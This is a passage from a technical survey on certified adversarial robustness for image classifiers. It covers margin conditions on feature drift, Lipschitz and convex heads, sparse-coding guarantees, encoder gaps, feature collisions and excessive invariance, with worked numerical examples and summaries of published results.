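| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
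| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

For a single encoder, a large drift was a useful warning that the new classifier might not be robust. The ImageNet encoder had an average drift of 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on Intel Image, where the new classifier remained robust. On CIFAR-10 the drift was 15.7, almost no test image met the condition, and accuracy fell from 92% to 16% under attack. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the ImageNet photographs and the CIFAR-10 images, which they had enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels across.

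Comparing drifts between encoders is misleading, as expected from the rescaling argument. The ImageNet encoder moved its features by 2.75 on Intel Image, nearly three times as far as the CIFAR-100 encoder did on CIFAR-10. Yet 56.2% of the Intel images met the condition, compared with 13.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. Part of the difference comes from the heads. The longest weight vector had length 1.4 for Intel Image and 4.4 for CIFAR-10, and the same lead in score generally corresponds to a larger distance in feature space when the weight vectors are shorter.

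These percentages are estimates, not certified accuracies, because the true drift may be larger than the drift the attack found. The true share of images that meet the condition may therefore be smaller. Every image that met the estimated condition kept its label under attack, which agrees with the theorem.

The loss theorem also held in all six cases, but its bound was loose, at roughly 12 to 55 times the measured rise in average loss. With the CIFAR-100 encoder and CIFAR-10, for example, attacks raised the average loss by 0.74, while the bound was about 8.6.

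Nern and colleagues also use the loss theorem to argue for keeping the head's weights small. In the same case, a penalty on the weights cut the longest weight vector from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. The smaller rise in loss does not necessarily mean that the labels became more robust. The heads have no constants b_k, so halving every weight halves all the scores, which can make the loss respond less to an attack without changing any label. Relative to the size of the head, the rise in loss grew a little.

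Finally, a drift measurement applies only to the encoder it was made on. When Nern and colleagues retrained the whole CIFAR-100 network for CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.9% to 94.2%, but the drift rose from 0.98 to 8.93 and accuracy under attack fell from 42.2% to 3.9%.

### Why the condition is not necessary

Many inputs keep their label without meeting the condition. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, the classifier got 42.2% of CIFAR-10 images right under attack, about three times the share that met the condition. The gap was wider when Nern and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to only 64 pixels for the ImageNet encoder. Accuracy under attack was 48%, but only 0.1% of the images met the condition.

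The Cauchy-Schwarz step is one reason for the gap. Ties aside, the label is safe exactly when, for every rival j and every allowed δ,

(w_y − w_j) · (Φ(x) − Φ(x + δ)) < s_y(x) − s_j(x).

Only feature movement along w_y − w_j affects the choice between classes y and j, but the drift includes movement in every direction. The earlier input P = (3, 4) has a normalised margin of 3. Adding a third feature equal to 1,000x₁, with zero weight in the head, raises the drift at ε = 0.1 from 0.1 to about 100, so P no longer meets the condition. Yet every label stays the same, so a robust decision does not require stable features. End-to-end Lipschitz certificates can avoid this problem because they bound the change in the scores directly.

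### Non-linear heads

For a non-linear head, which has no fixed weight differences, we can use the Lipschitz constant K instead. If the features move by an ℓ2 distance d, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 K d. Luo and colleagues prove this bound for any function with several outputs. The label therefore cannot change if d is less than the margin divided by √2 K.

This version of the condition is cruder because it uses one constant for all pairs of classes. For the linear head in the three-class example, K is about 8.23, so the guaranteed distance in feature space falls from 0.2 to 0.086. We could no longer certify the input at a budget of 0.1, although no perturbation within that budget can change its label.

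Some heads have no finite K. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) models each class as a Gaussian distribution over the features. This makes the scores quadratic, so they can become steeper without limit as the features move away from the centre of a class. The proof instead uses how the margin changes around the particular input.

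### The norm of the prediction function

Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, apply the same reasoning to ordinary convolutional networks by dividing them differently into features and head. They start from the kernel feature map of Bietti and Mairal, which is fixed and non-expansive. They then treat the trained network f, with a smooth approximation of its activation function, as a linear function of those features:

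f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩.

Everything the network has learned is now in the head. Suppose there are two classes and the sign of f(x) decides between them. Cauchy-Schwarz gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖f‖ ‖x − x′‖,

so the label cannot change within a distance of |f(x)| / ‖f‖. The norm of the prediction function, ‖f‖, plays the part of the weight vector's length.

The feature map now comes with a bound on the drift, but the head is still difficult because Bietti and colleagues cannot compute ‖f‖. They bound it from above using the layers' spectral norms, which are the largest factors by which the layers stretch a vector, and from below by searching for the perturbation that changes f most. A certificate needs the upper bound, because underestimating ‖f‖ would make the radius too large.

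The two bounds can move in opposite directions. Bietti and colleagues used adversarial training on an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10. As they strengthened the attack, the lower bound fell, but the product of the spectral norms rose. They suggest that such networks may be stable only near the training data. This would explain how a network can resist attacks on many test images even though a bound on ‖f‖ proves little about its robustness. Limiting the spectral norms alone did not produce robust networks, but it helped when combined with adversarial training.

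They also prove a bound on the error rate for new inputs under attack. With high probability, this rate is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the share of training examples whose normalised margin is below a threshold slightly above 2ε, where the normalised margin is f(x)/‖f‖, counted as negative when the predicted label is wrong. The second term becomes small for large training sets. This bound does not certify any particular input, and it also requires a good upper bound on ‖f‖.

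### Convex heads that certify one class

A head can also give certificates without a known Lipschitz constant. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) does this for two classes, but gives certificates for only one of them. The method is meant for problems such as spam filtering, where attackers disguise spam as ordinary mail and have no reason to do the opposite.

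Their classifier combines a feature map Φ that has a known Lipschitz constant L with a convex function g, and it picks the sensitive class (spam, for instance) when g(Φ(x)) > 0. A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes. The slope at a single point therefore limits how fast g can fall in any direction:

g(Φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(Φ(x)) − ‖∇g(Φ(x))‖ · L‖δ‖.

The label is safe as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

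g(Φ(x)) / (L ‖∇g(Φ(x))‖).

This formula again divides a score by the size of the head and the stretching of the features, but it uses the gradient at one point instead of the fixed weight vector. It works for any ℓp norm, provided that we measure the gradient in the matching dual norm.

The formula certifies only one class, as an example with a single feature z and g(z) = z² − 1 shows. At z = 2, the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the formula gives a radius of 0.75. The true distance to the boundary, at z = 1, is 1. At z = 0, the score is −1, so the classifier predicts the other class. The slope there is zero, so the tangent never reaches zero, although the boundary is only 1 away. A tangent cannot certify robustness for this class because g may rise much faster than the tangent does.

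If Φ leaves the input unchanged, the inputs in the class without certificates form a convex set, so the classifier cannot, for example, certify a cluster surrounded by a ring of the other class. Pfrommer and colleagues fix this with the feature map (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour of the dataset. The map's Lipschitz constant is at most √2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞.

They tested the method on pairs of digits, clothing types and animals, and on malware files converted to images. Its ℓ1 certificates were similar to or larger than those of the competing methods, and its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates were comparable. Each certificate for CIFAR-10 cats and dogs took about two milliseconds, compared with nearly six seconds for randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input.

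In the malware images, each pixel stands for one byte, so an ℓ1 radius of r covers arbitrary changes to r bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues regard this as mainly illustrative, because an attacker can change far more bytes by reordering unrelated instructions without affecting what the program does.

The restriction to a convex head makes training harder. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a convex network could correctly classify every cat and dog image in the CIFAR-10 training set, even without the added feature map, but the one they trained reached only 73.4% accuracy.

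With more than two classes, each lead is a difference of two scores, and the difference of two convex functions may not be convex. Pfrommer and colleagues propose making the sensitive class's score convex and all the others concave, so that each of its leads is convex, but this again certifies only one class. For malware, they used a convex classifier to separate malware from clean files and then an ordinary network to identify which of 24 families the malware belongs to. The certificates ensure that a small change cannot make detected malware pass as clean, but they do not guarantee that the predicted family stays the same.

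## Sparse-coding networks, where a feature theorem was extended to the label

Most theories of stable features only bound how far the features drift. Sparse-coding theory led to a theorem about the features of convolutional networks in 2016, and in 2018 some of the same researchers extended the theory to the label. Later work replaced the theory's assumptions about images with quantities that we can measure for each input.

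### Signals made of a few atoms

Sparse coding describes a signal x as a combination of a few building blocks from a large stock:

x = Dγ.

The matrix D is the dictionary. Its columns, called atoms, are the building blocks of the signal, and each has length 1. The code γ lists how much of each atom the signal contains, and most of its entries are zero. For example, a small patch of a photograph showing a single edge may need only one or two edge-shaped atoms.

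A dictionary often has more atoms than the signal has coordinates, so many codes produce the same signal. We can still identify the sparse one if the atoms don't resemble each other too closely. The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It is 0 if all the atoms are perpendicular and 1 if two of them are identical up to sign. If a code has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zero entries, no other code for the same signal is as sparse. With μ = 0.05 the limit is 10.5, which covers signals made of up to ten atoms.

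The restricted isometry constant δ_k is a finer measure. It is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_k)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖v‖²

for every vector v with at most k non-zero entries. If δ_k is small, codes that differ in at most k entries produce signals about as far apart as the codes themselves. Computing δ_k exactly is generally intractable, but it is at most (k − 1)μ.

### A ReLU layer as a search for the code

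The simplest way to recover a code is thresholding, which takes the inner product of the signal with every atom and keeps only the large ones. If the code has no negative entries, the estimate for atom i is

max(d_i · x − β, 0),

where d_i is the atom and β is the threshold. This is also the output of a unit in an ordinary neural network with weight vector d_i, bias −β and the activation function max(z, 0), known as ReLU. Excluding negative entries costs nothing, because we can add the negative of each atom to the dictionary.

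Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, built a theory of deep networks on this identity. They assume that the code of an image is itself a sparse combination of atoms from a second dictionary, and so on through K layers:

x = D₁γ₁, γ₁ = D₂γ₂, …, γ_(K−1) = D_K γ_K.

Running the network is then the same as thresholding layer by layer, with the filters as atoms and the features as estimates of the codes.

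These estimates are imperfect even without noise. Take the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so that μ = 0.6, and the signal (2, 0), which is twice the first atom. Its inner products with the atoms are 2 and 1.2, although it contains none of the second atom. Thresholding at 1.3 finds the right atom but gives the code (0.7, 0) instead of the true code (2, 0).

Papyan and colleagues proved that a deep network can do the same in every layer. They count non-zero entries locally, because a limit on the total would allow very few atoms in a large image. Let n be the largest number of non-zero entries in a layer's code that contribute to any one patch of the layer's input. If n is below ½(1 + 1/μ) in every layer, the codes are unique. Under a stricter sparsity condition, and with suitable thresholds, the network finds exactly the right atoms in every layer even when the image contains bounded noise.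 If the layer's input has an error of at most e in any patch, the error in its code is at most

√q (e + (n − 1)μM + β)

in any patch, where q is the largest number of non-zero entries in a patch of the code and M is the size of the largest entry. They proved this for a two-sided version of ReLU that also keeps large negative values.

Papyan and colleagues point out that it is unsurprising for a small change of input to have a bounded effect on a network's features. Their theorem shows that the features also stay near the codes that generated the image, which is a different kind of stability. The theorem does not involve labels, and they restricted their study to feature extraction.

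### From the code to the label

*Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (Romano, Aberdam and colleagues, 2018) added the classification step, which the earlier analysis had ignored. In the paper's basic two-class model, every input x has a true code γ with at most k non-zero entries, and the sign of w · γ + b determines the input's true label. The margin is the absolute value of w · γ + b.

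The classifier receives a perturbed input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. It finds the sparsest code γ̂ for which ‖x′ − Dγ̂‖ ≤ ε, then takes the sign of w · γ̂ + b. The proof that this sign is correct has four steps.

1. The true code γ also satisfies the classifier's constraint, so γ̂ has at most k non-zero entries. The difference γ̂ − γ therefore has at most 2k.
2. Both Dγ and Dγ̂ lie within ε of x′, so they are at most 2ε apart.
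3. By the definition of the restricted isometry constant, (1 − δ_2k)‖γ̂ − γ‖² ≤ 4ε². The code error is therefore at most 2ε/√(1 − δ_2k).
4. By Cauchy-Schwarz, this error changes the score by at most ‖w‖ times its length.

The label is therefore safe if

2ε‖w‖/√(1 − δ_2k) < margin.

This is the same margin condition, with the code error in place of the feature drift. With ‖w‖ = 1, a margin of 1 and δ_2k = 0.19, √(1 − δ_2k) is 0.9 and the label cannot change for any ε below 0.45.

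The theorem requires a sparser representation to guarantee robustness to larger perturbations. With coherence μ = 0.05 and the same margin and weights, it allows ten non-zero entries when ε is close to zero, six when ε is 0.3 and two when ε is 0.45.

Under the model's assumptions, this guarantee is stronger than an ordinary certificate because it shows that the label is correct, not only constant. The classifier does not need to find the right atoms, as long as the code error is small enough. But the guarantee depends on the true label being a linear function of the true code, which we cannot check for a new image.

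For more than two classes, Romano and colleagues replace ‖w‖ with the largest distance between any two classes' weight vectors. This is cruder than the normalised margin, which uses a separate distance for each rival class. Adding a class can increase the largest distance but never reduce it, so the condition tends to be harder to meet with more classes.

### Thresholding, basis pursuit and depth

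Searching for the sparsest code is too slow in general, so Romano and colleagues also analysed two practical methods. One is layered thresholding, which is the ordinary forward pass. The other is layered basis pursuit, which computes each layer's code by minimising

½‖y − Dγ‖² + ξ‖γ‖₁,

where y is the previous layer's output and ξ sets the penalty on large codes. Because it fits all the atoms jointly, basis pursuit can account for their overlap. In the two-atom example it gives the code (2 − ξ, 0), so a small penalty leaves a small error, whereas thresholding has to subtract at least 1.2 to remove the second atom.

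The table compares the conditions for a single layer whose input has an error of at most e in any patch. The smallest and largest non-zero entries of the code have sizes m and M.

| | Layered thresholding | Layered basis pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries allowed (n) | fewer than ½(1 + m/(μM)) − e/(μM) | at most ⅓(1 + 1/μ) |
| Bound on the new error | √q (e + (n − 1)μM + β) | 7.5 √q e |
| Bound when e = 0 | positive | zero |

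Romano and colleagues conclude that basis pursuit is more robust than thresholding, partly because its sparsity condition is less strict and does not depend on the ratio m/M. By their formulas, however, the condition is less strict only if m is less than about two thirds of M or the noise is large enough. Its error bound is not always better either. If the atoms are perpendicular, the threshold need only be slightly larger than e, and the error bound for thresholding is then about 2√q e. Basis pursuit has the clearest advantage when atoms overlap and their amounts vary widely, which is plausible for images.

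In both methods, the output error of one layer is the input error of the next. For basis pursuit, the bound after i layers is the original perturbation times 7.5 to the power i, times the product of the √q factors. With four non-zero entries per patch, each layer multiplies the bound by 15, which gives a factor of 3,375 after three layers and about 2.6 billion after eight. The Lipschitz bound on AlexNet's eight layers is about 793,000.

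The label is safe under basis pursuit if the margin exceeds 7.5‖w‖√N times the bound on the last layer's error, where N is the number of non-zero entries in the entire last code. N appears because the head uses the entire code, while the error bound covers only one patch at a time. N is usually larger for larger images, so the same guarantee requires a larger margin.

Real errors may grow much more slowly than these bounds. The bound that Papyan and colleagues proved at least doubles with each layer, even when the search for the codes is ideal. They suggest that an analysis of random noise might show slower growth, but such an analysis would not help against an attacker who chooses the perturbation.

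### Tests on synthetic signals and images

Romano and colleagues first tested one-layer classifiers on synthetic signals whose true dictionary and codes they knew. Each code had four non-zero entries with sizes between 1 and 2, and they kept only signals with a margin of at least 1. They attacked the classifiers with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in the direction that most increases the loss to first order.

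With 40 atoms in 100 dimensions, thresholding and basis pursuit both had positive theoretical bounds and performed almost equally well under attack. Both withstood larger perturbations than their bounds guaranteed. With 150 atoms in 100 dimensions, the bound for thresholding fell to zero, and basis pursuit was visibly more robust in practice.

The bound collapsed because the dictionary had too many atoms for its dimension. For a signal whose largest entry is 2, the thresholding theorem allows perturbations up to 0.25 − 7μ, which reaches zero when the coherence μ is about 0.036. Any 150 unit vectors in 100 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.058, so no dictionary of this size could have given a guarantee for all these signals. The first test was much easier because 40 atoms in 100 dimensions can all be perpendicular.

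The plotted bound for basis pursuit is less certain because it comes from a one-layer corollary whose sparsity factor is inconsistent with the general theorem. The accuracies under attack do not depend on this formula.

They then trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adding the repeated calculations of basis pursuit as extra steps inside the first three layers. Without these steps, the network is an ordinary feed-forward one with the same number of parameters. The version with basis pursuit was consistently more accurate under attack on all three datasets.

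This is only weak evidence for the theorems. The one-step attack may miss many adversarial examples, and a stronger attack could change the size of the gap. Each version also learned its own filters, so the versions differed in more than how they computed the codes. For CIFAR, the sparse-coding layers fed into a four-layer network instead of the linear head that the theorems assume.

Romano and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions do not hold in these experiments. Some of them are nearer to the truth than others:

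- **Sparse codes.** Natural images are approximately sparse in a suitable dictionary, which is why sparse coding works well in image processing. We can treat the part that the dictionary does not explain as noise, but it then uses up some of the perturbation budget. The layered theorems also need sparse codes in every layer.
- **A known dictionary.** The theorems assume that the network's filters are the atoms that generated the image. Training for classification gives no reason to expect this.
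- **Low coherence.** A convolutional dictionary contains every shifted copy of each filter, and a smooth filter closely resembles its copy one pixel away. If their inner product is 0.9, the limit ½(1 + 1/μ) is about 1.06, which allows a single non-zero entry in each neighbourhood.
- **A positive margin for every image.** The theorems use the smallest margin over all the data, so one ambiguous image is enough to make the guarantee useless. This is the easiest assumption to remove, because the proof also works with the margin of an individual input.

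### The encoder gap

In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) removed the assumption that a sparse code generated the image. Their classifier has one layer of basis pursuit, with penalty λ, followed by a linear head. In place of a true code, they use a property of the computed code φ(x) that we can measure for each input.

Let r = x − Dφ(x) be the part of the input that the code leaves unexplained. For every atom in use, the inner product of the atom with r has size exactly λ. For every other atom, it has size at most λ. The slack

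λ − |d_i · r|

therefore measures how far atom i is from entering the code. The encoder gap τ_s is the (s + 1)-th smallest slack, so all but s of the atoms have a slack of at least τ_s.

Suppose that we move the input by at most ε. Sulam and colleagues prove that the reconstruction Dφ(x) also moves by at most ε, whatever the dictionary. The remainder r then moves by at most 2ε, and so does each inner product with an atom of length 1. If τ_s > 2ε, all but s atoms stay out of the code. The codes before and after the perturbation then differ in at most s entries, and the restricted isometry constant gives

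drift(x, ε) ≤ ε/√(1 − δ_s).

This bound has no factor of 2, unlike the code error above, because the proof compares two computed codes instead of comparing one with an unknown true code. Applying the margin condition gives the certificate

the smaller of τ_s/2 and √(1 − δ_s) × margin/c,

where c is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. We can calculate this for every s and keep the largest result. A larger s increases the gap but also tends to increase δ_s. Since δ_s is hard to compute, Sulam and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that adds up the inner products between one atom and several others.

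In the two-atom example with λ = 0.2, the signal (2, 0) has the code (1.8, 0) and the remainder (0.2, 0). The second atom's inner product with the remainder is 0.12, so its slack is 0.08. The theorem guarantees that this atom stays out of the code for perturbations up to 0.04, although a perturbation of 0.1 would be needed to bring it in. If the head's boundary is 0.3 away in feature space, the certificate for s = 1 is 0.04, limited by the encoder gap rather than the margin.

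Sulam and colleagues measured positive encoder gaps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, so real images can meet this assumption. However, the certificate is useful only if the gap exceeds twice the perturbation budget.

They computed certificates for a dictionary of 256 atoms trained on MNIST, with penalties on overlap between atoms and on large weights in the head. On 200 test images, the certified accuracy was comparable to that of randomized smoothing. Their certificate is deterministic and takes little computation, whereas the smoothing certificates had a 0.01% probability of failure and needed a separate noise level for each trade-off between accuracy and radius.

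No slack can exceed λ, so this formula cannot certify an ℓ2 radius above λ/2. The two models had λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, which limits their radii to 0.1 and 0.15. A larger λ raises the limit but makes the code discard more of the image. The theory assumes inputs of length at most 1, so we cannot compare these radii directly with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

The limit is avoidable when there are fewer atoms than pixels, as in the MNIST model. If the atoms are linearly independent, a bound on the movement of Dφ(x) also bounds the movement of φ(x), and no atom needs to stay out of the code. In the two-atom example, this argument raises the certificate from 0.04 to about 0.19. The encoder gap is essential for dictionaries with more atoms than coordinates, where very different codes can produce the same signal.

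Sulam and colleagues also bound the average loss on new inputs under attack. The main term of the bound grows with the number of pixels times the number of atoms, divided by the number of training images. With 784 pixels, 256 atoms and 60,000 images, that term exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative for their MNIST model. The certificates for individual images do not depend on this bound.

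### Inactive units in ordinary networks

The encoder gap works because some entries of the code stay at zero throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Ordinary ReLU networks have the same property, since a unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. In *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, Muthukumar and Sulam (2022) use this to certify deep networks without assuming any dictionary, and recover the encoder-gap certificate as a special case.

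Suppose a unit with weight vector w and bias b is inactive on input t, so that w · t + b is negative. It stays inactive as long as t moves by less than |w · t + b|/‖w‖. Within that distance, we can delete the unit without changing the network's output. The remaining weight matrix is smaller, and its spectral norm may be smaller too.

For example, a layer might have two inputs and two units. The first unit has weights (1, 0) and bias 0, and the second has weights (0, 3) and bias −1.5. The full weight matrix has a spectral norm of 3. At the input (1, 0), the second unit's weighted input is −1.5, so the unit stays inactive for perturbations up to 1.5/3 = 0.5. Removing this unit reduces the spectral norm to 1. If the normalised margin is 0.6, the full matrix gives a certificate of 0.6/3 = 0.2. The reduced matrix gives 0.6/1 = 0.6, but it applies only while the second unit stays inactive, so the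 certificate is 0.5.

We can keep some inactive units. Deleting one that is barely inactive would make the permitted distance almost zero, so it is better to keep it and accept a slightly larger spectral norm. The reduced network is still non-linear because the remaining units may switch on and off. For a deep network, we divide each layer's permitted distance by the stretching of the reduced layers before it, then take the smallest result. Muthukumar and Sulam use a binary search over the radius to decide how many units to delete in each layer.

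Their final certificate is the smaller of this distance and

margin/(2‖A‖ℓ),

where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm of the head and ℓ is the product of the reduced layers' spectral norms. The factor 2 is unnecessarily cautious, since √2 is enough for a difference between two scores. When the margin is the limiting factor, using √2 would enlarge the radius by about 41%.

The gain depends on how many units are inactive. In a network that Muthukumar and Sulam trained on MNIST, at most half the units in each layer were active for any input they checked. In typical settings, the reduced matrices lowered the bound on the Lipschitz constant by a factor of two to three. That reduction is useful for a small network, but it would still leave AlexNet with a bound in the hundreds of thousands.

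They compared their certificates with FastLip and RecurJac, which bound how fast a network's scores can change near an input. The test networks had two hidden layers of 500 units and classified MNIST digits or photographed house numbers from SVHN. On ordinarily trained networks, RecurJac certified the most inputs, and the new method was comparable to FastLip. When training also encouraged the weight vectors within each layer to be perpendicular, the new method had the highest certified accuracy on MNIST and was among the best on SVHN. It also took considerably less time.

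The method thus works best on networks already trained to limit how much they stretch their inputs. Muthukumar and Sulam left convolutional networks and ImageNet to future work. The deletion argument also weakens as the budget grows, because fewer units are certain to stay inactive. Once none are, the certificate reduces to the one from the full network's Lipschitz bound.

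## When stable features leave the decision fragile

Stable features leave the decision fragile when the margin condition fails, either because different classes lie too close together in feature space or because the supposed bound on feature drift does not cover every perturbation. Even when the condition holds, a perturbation can change what the input shows, in which case the label that provably stays the same is now wrong.

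### Classes too close in feature space

Scattering features allow a direct test because a theorem bounds their drift. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) trained a linear head on the scattering features of ImageNet photographs. Its top-1 accuracy over the 1,000 classes was 17.4%, compared with 12.9% for a convolutional network with random filters. They then attacked the classifier by changing every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient towards a chosen wrong class. A step of 0.15 changed the label of one photograph from "tiger cat", with probability 0.35, to "magnetic compass", with probability 0.02. They concluded that a Lipschitz constant of 1 is not enough for robustness when the head is linear.

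The paper shows this one image and does not give the pixel scale or a success rate. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a step of 0.15 is nearly ten times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The example therefore shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are at small budgets.

The theorem also allows many failures at small budgets, because it bounds drift in the ℓ2 norm. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 6.1. The theorem therefore protects only images whose normalised margin exceeds 6.1. A head that misclassifies most images is unlikely to produce such wide margins.

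Oyallon and colleagues suggested that a non-linear classifier designed to resist noise might do better. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put a small convolutional network on top of scattering features and tested it on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The non-linear classifier alone did not help. It classified 76.4% of clean images correctly, but almost none under attack.

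The scattering network had practically no robustness without random Gaussian noise added to its features, in training and in use. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, clean accuracy fell to 50.8%, but accuracy was 24.0% under projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps, and 41.4% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is usually stronger. The randomness probably hindered AutoAttack, so 24.0% is the better upper bound on true robust accuracy. The noisy network came fairly close to an adversarially trained network without wavelets, which had 58.1% clean accuracy and 26.2% under whichever of the two attacks was stronger against it.

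### Classes that collide

A better head can help only if the features still separate the classes. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, calculate when no head can work. Two inputs u and v from different classes collide if an attacker can move u to ũ and v to ṽ, each within the budget, so that Φ(ũ) = Φ(ṽ). Every head then gives ũ and ṽ the same label, so it misclassifies at least one of them.

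Without a feature map, two inputs collide only when the attacker moves both to the same point, which takes a budget of half the distance between them. A feature map can lower this budget. Suppose the inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 5), and the only feature is the first coordinate. The inputs are about 5.1 apart, so without the feature map they collide at a budget of 2.55. Their features are only 1 apart, so with the feature map they collide at 0.5. Dropping a coordinate never increases a distance, so this feature map is as stable as scattering in the ℓ2 norm, yet it reduces the budget the attacker needs to about a fifth.

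ReLU has a similar effect because it maps all negative numbers to zero. Bhagoji and colleagues give the example of u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5), with ReLU applied to each coordinate. If u moves to (4, 0) and v moves to (4, −5), both have the features (4, 0). Each move has length 5, whereas moving both points to their midpoint would take moves of length 6.02.

For a linear feature map, a formula gives the smallest budget at which two inputs collide. For a ReLU network, Bhagoji and colleagues search for it:

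1. Start with both inputs at their midpoint, where they certainly collide.
2. Note which units are active. As long as this pattern stays fixed, the network is linear, and a convex program finds the cheapest collision.
3. If the solution lies at the edge of the region where the pattern holds, switch the units responsible and solve again. Stop when this no longer lowers the cost.

Every collision the search finds is real, though it may miss the one that requires the least change. A modified version of a standard gradient attack found far fewer collisions.

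The final step turns collisions into a bound on the loss. Bhagoji and colleagues draw a graph with one node per training image and an edge between any two images of different classes that collide within the budget. If a head correctly labels images u and v with probabilities q_u and q_v even under attack, an edge between them means that q_u + q_v ≤ 1. Minimising the average loss under these constraints gives a lower bound on the loss of every possible head. If all the images can be paired off along edges, no head can have an average cross-entropy loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss from guessing between two classes with equal probability.

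These bounds were computed for two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with ℓ2 budgets from 2 to 6, and plotted against the bound that applies to any classifier of the raw images. In a small fully connected network, the first linear layer raised the bound, and the first ReLU layer raised it considerably further. The second linear layer added little, but the second ReLU layer had a measurable effect, especially after ordinary training. Adversarial training gave smaller bounds on the loss than ordinary training, with diminishing returns as the training budget grew. Narrower networks had higher bounds. The first linear layer of a convolutional network did not raise the bound, because it has more outputs than inputs and so need not discard information.

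Bhagoji and colleagues infer that features should not have a lower effective dimension than the input. They also note that one-to-one activation functions, such as the sigmoid, cause no new collisions. This is only weakly reassuring, because the bound allows arbitrarily steep heads. A layer that shrinks some direction by a factor of a million also causes no collisions, but the head must magnify that direction a million times to use it.

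Even the distance between two inputs' features does not determine when they collide, because perturbations of the same size can make one input's features drift further than another's. Suppose the only feature is the angle of a two-dimensional input, so that (1, 1) and (100, 100) both have the feature 45°. A perturbation of length 1 can change the first input's angle by up to 45°, but the second's by only about 0.4°.

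### Features that are too stable

In a collision, the attacker changes both inputs without changing what either shows. An attacker can also change what an input shows without changing the classifier's answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call this failure excessive invariance and study it in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

A simple example is a classifier that first rounds every pixel of an MNIST digit to black or white. Since nearly all the pixels are close to 0 or 1, a perturbation below 0.5 in ℓ∞ rarely changes the rounded image, so the classifier is very robust. But we can turn a one into a four by drawing the missing strokes at a brightness of 0.45. A person sees a four, but rounding erases the new strokes, so the classifier still classifies the image as a one.

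To test real classifiers, Jacobsen and colleagues altered 100 MNIST test images without consulting any model. For each image, they rotated, shifted and rescaled training images of other digits to find one that nearly matched it, then moved the image towards that match. One version of the attack changed as few pixels as possible, on average 26 of the 784. The other changed every pixel by at most 0.3. Forty people then labelled the results. Their most common label was a different digit from the original for 55 of the images with few changed pixels and for 21 of those with small changes everywhere.

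On the 21 images, every classifier tested kept the original label, except for one network that agreed with the human label on a single image. One of the classifiers had been adversarially trained in ℓ∞ and was among the most robust then known. Jacobsen and colleagues also conclude that robust training makes this failure more common, but their evidence for that is less clear. An undefended network did just as badly on the 21 images. On the 55 images, the undefended network agreed with people 54% of the time, and a network designed to resist changes to a few pixels agreed with them 38% of the time, or on about nine fewer images. Another robust model agreed with them 58% of the time.

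A certified classifier can be provably wrong on a perturbed image. Suppose it correctly labels an image of a one, with a certificate that the label will stay the same under any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.3. If a perturbation of that size makes the image look like a seven to people, the classifier is guaranteed to still call it a one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on certified MNIST classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using perturbations within the certified bound that change the digit people see. Certified accuracy does not count these errors because it is measured against the label of the original image only.

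The underlying problem is that a norm measures the size of a change, not its meaning. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of ℓ2 length 24 can brighten every pixel by about 0.06, which leaves the content intact, or turn a patch of 192 black pixels white, which could cover or create a small object. Jacobsen and colleagues give an example using an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball". A barely visible perturbation of it had length 24.3, while removing the ball and leaving a strawberry took only 23.2. Any ℓ2 budget large enough to allow that perturbation therefore also allows removing the ball.

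The objection is weaker at small budgets. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is about 76 of the 255 steps of brightness, nearly ten times the customary CIFAR-10 budget. Even then, most of the attempts did not change the digit people saw. A smaller budget would avoid many of the cases where the digit did change, but a single budget for a whole dataset is always a compromise, since Jacobsen and colleagues found that some digits are easier to turn into each other than others are.

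### Stability tested only with random noise

Experiments with random noise can greatly underestimate the feature drift. For a single feature w · x with a weight vector of length 1, the worst perturbation of length ε changes the feature by ε, but a random one typically changes it by about ε/√n, where n is the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so noise would make this feature look about 55 times more stable than it is.

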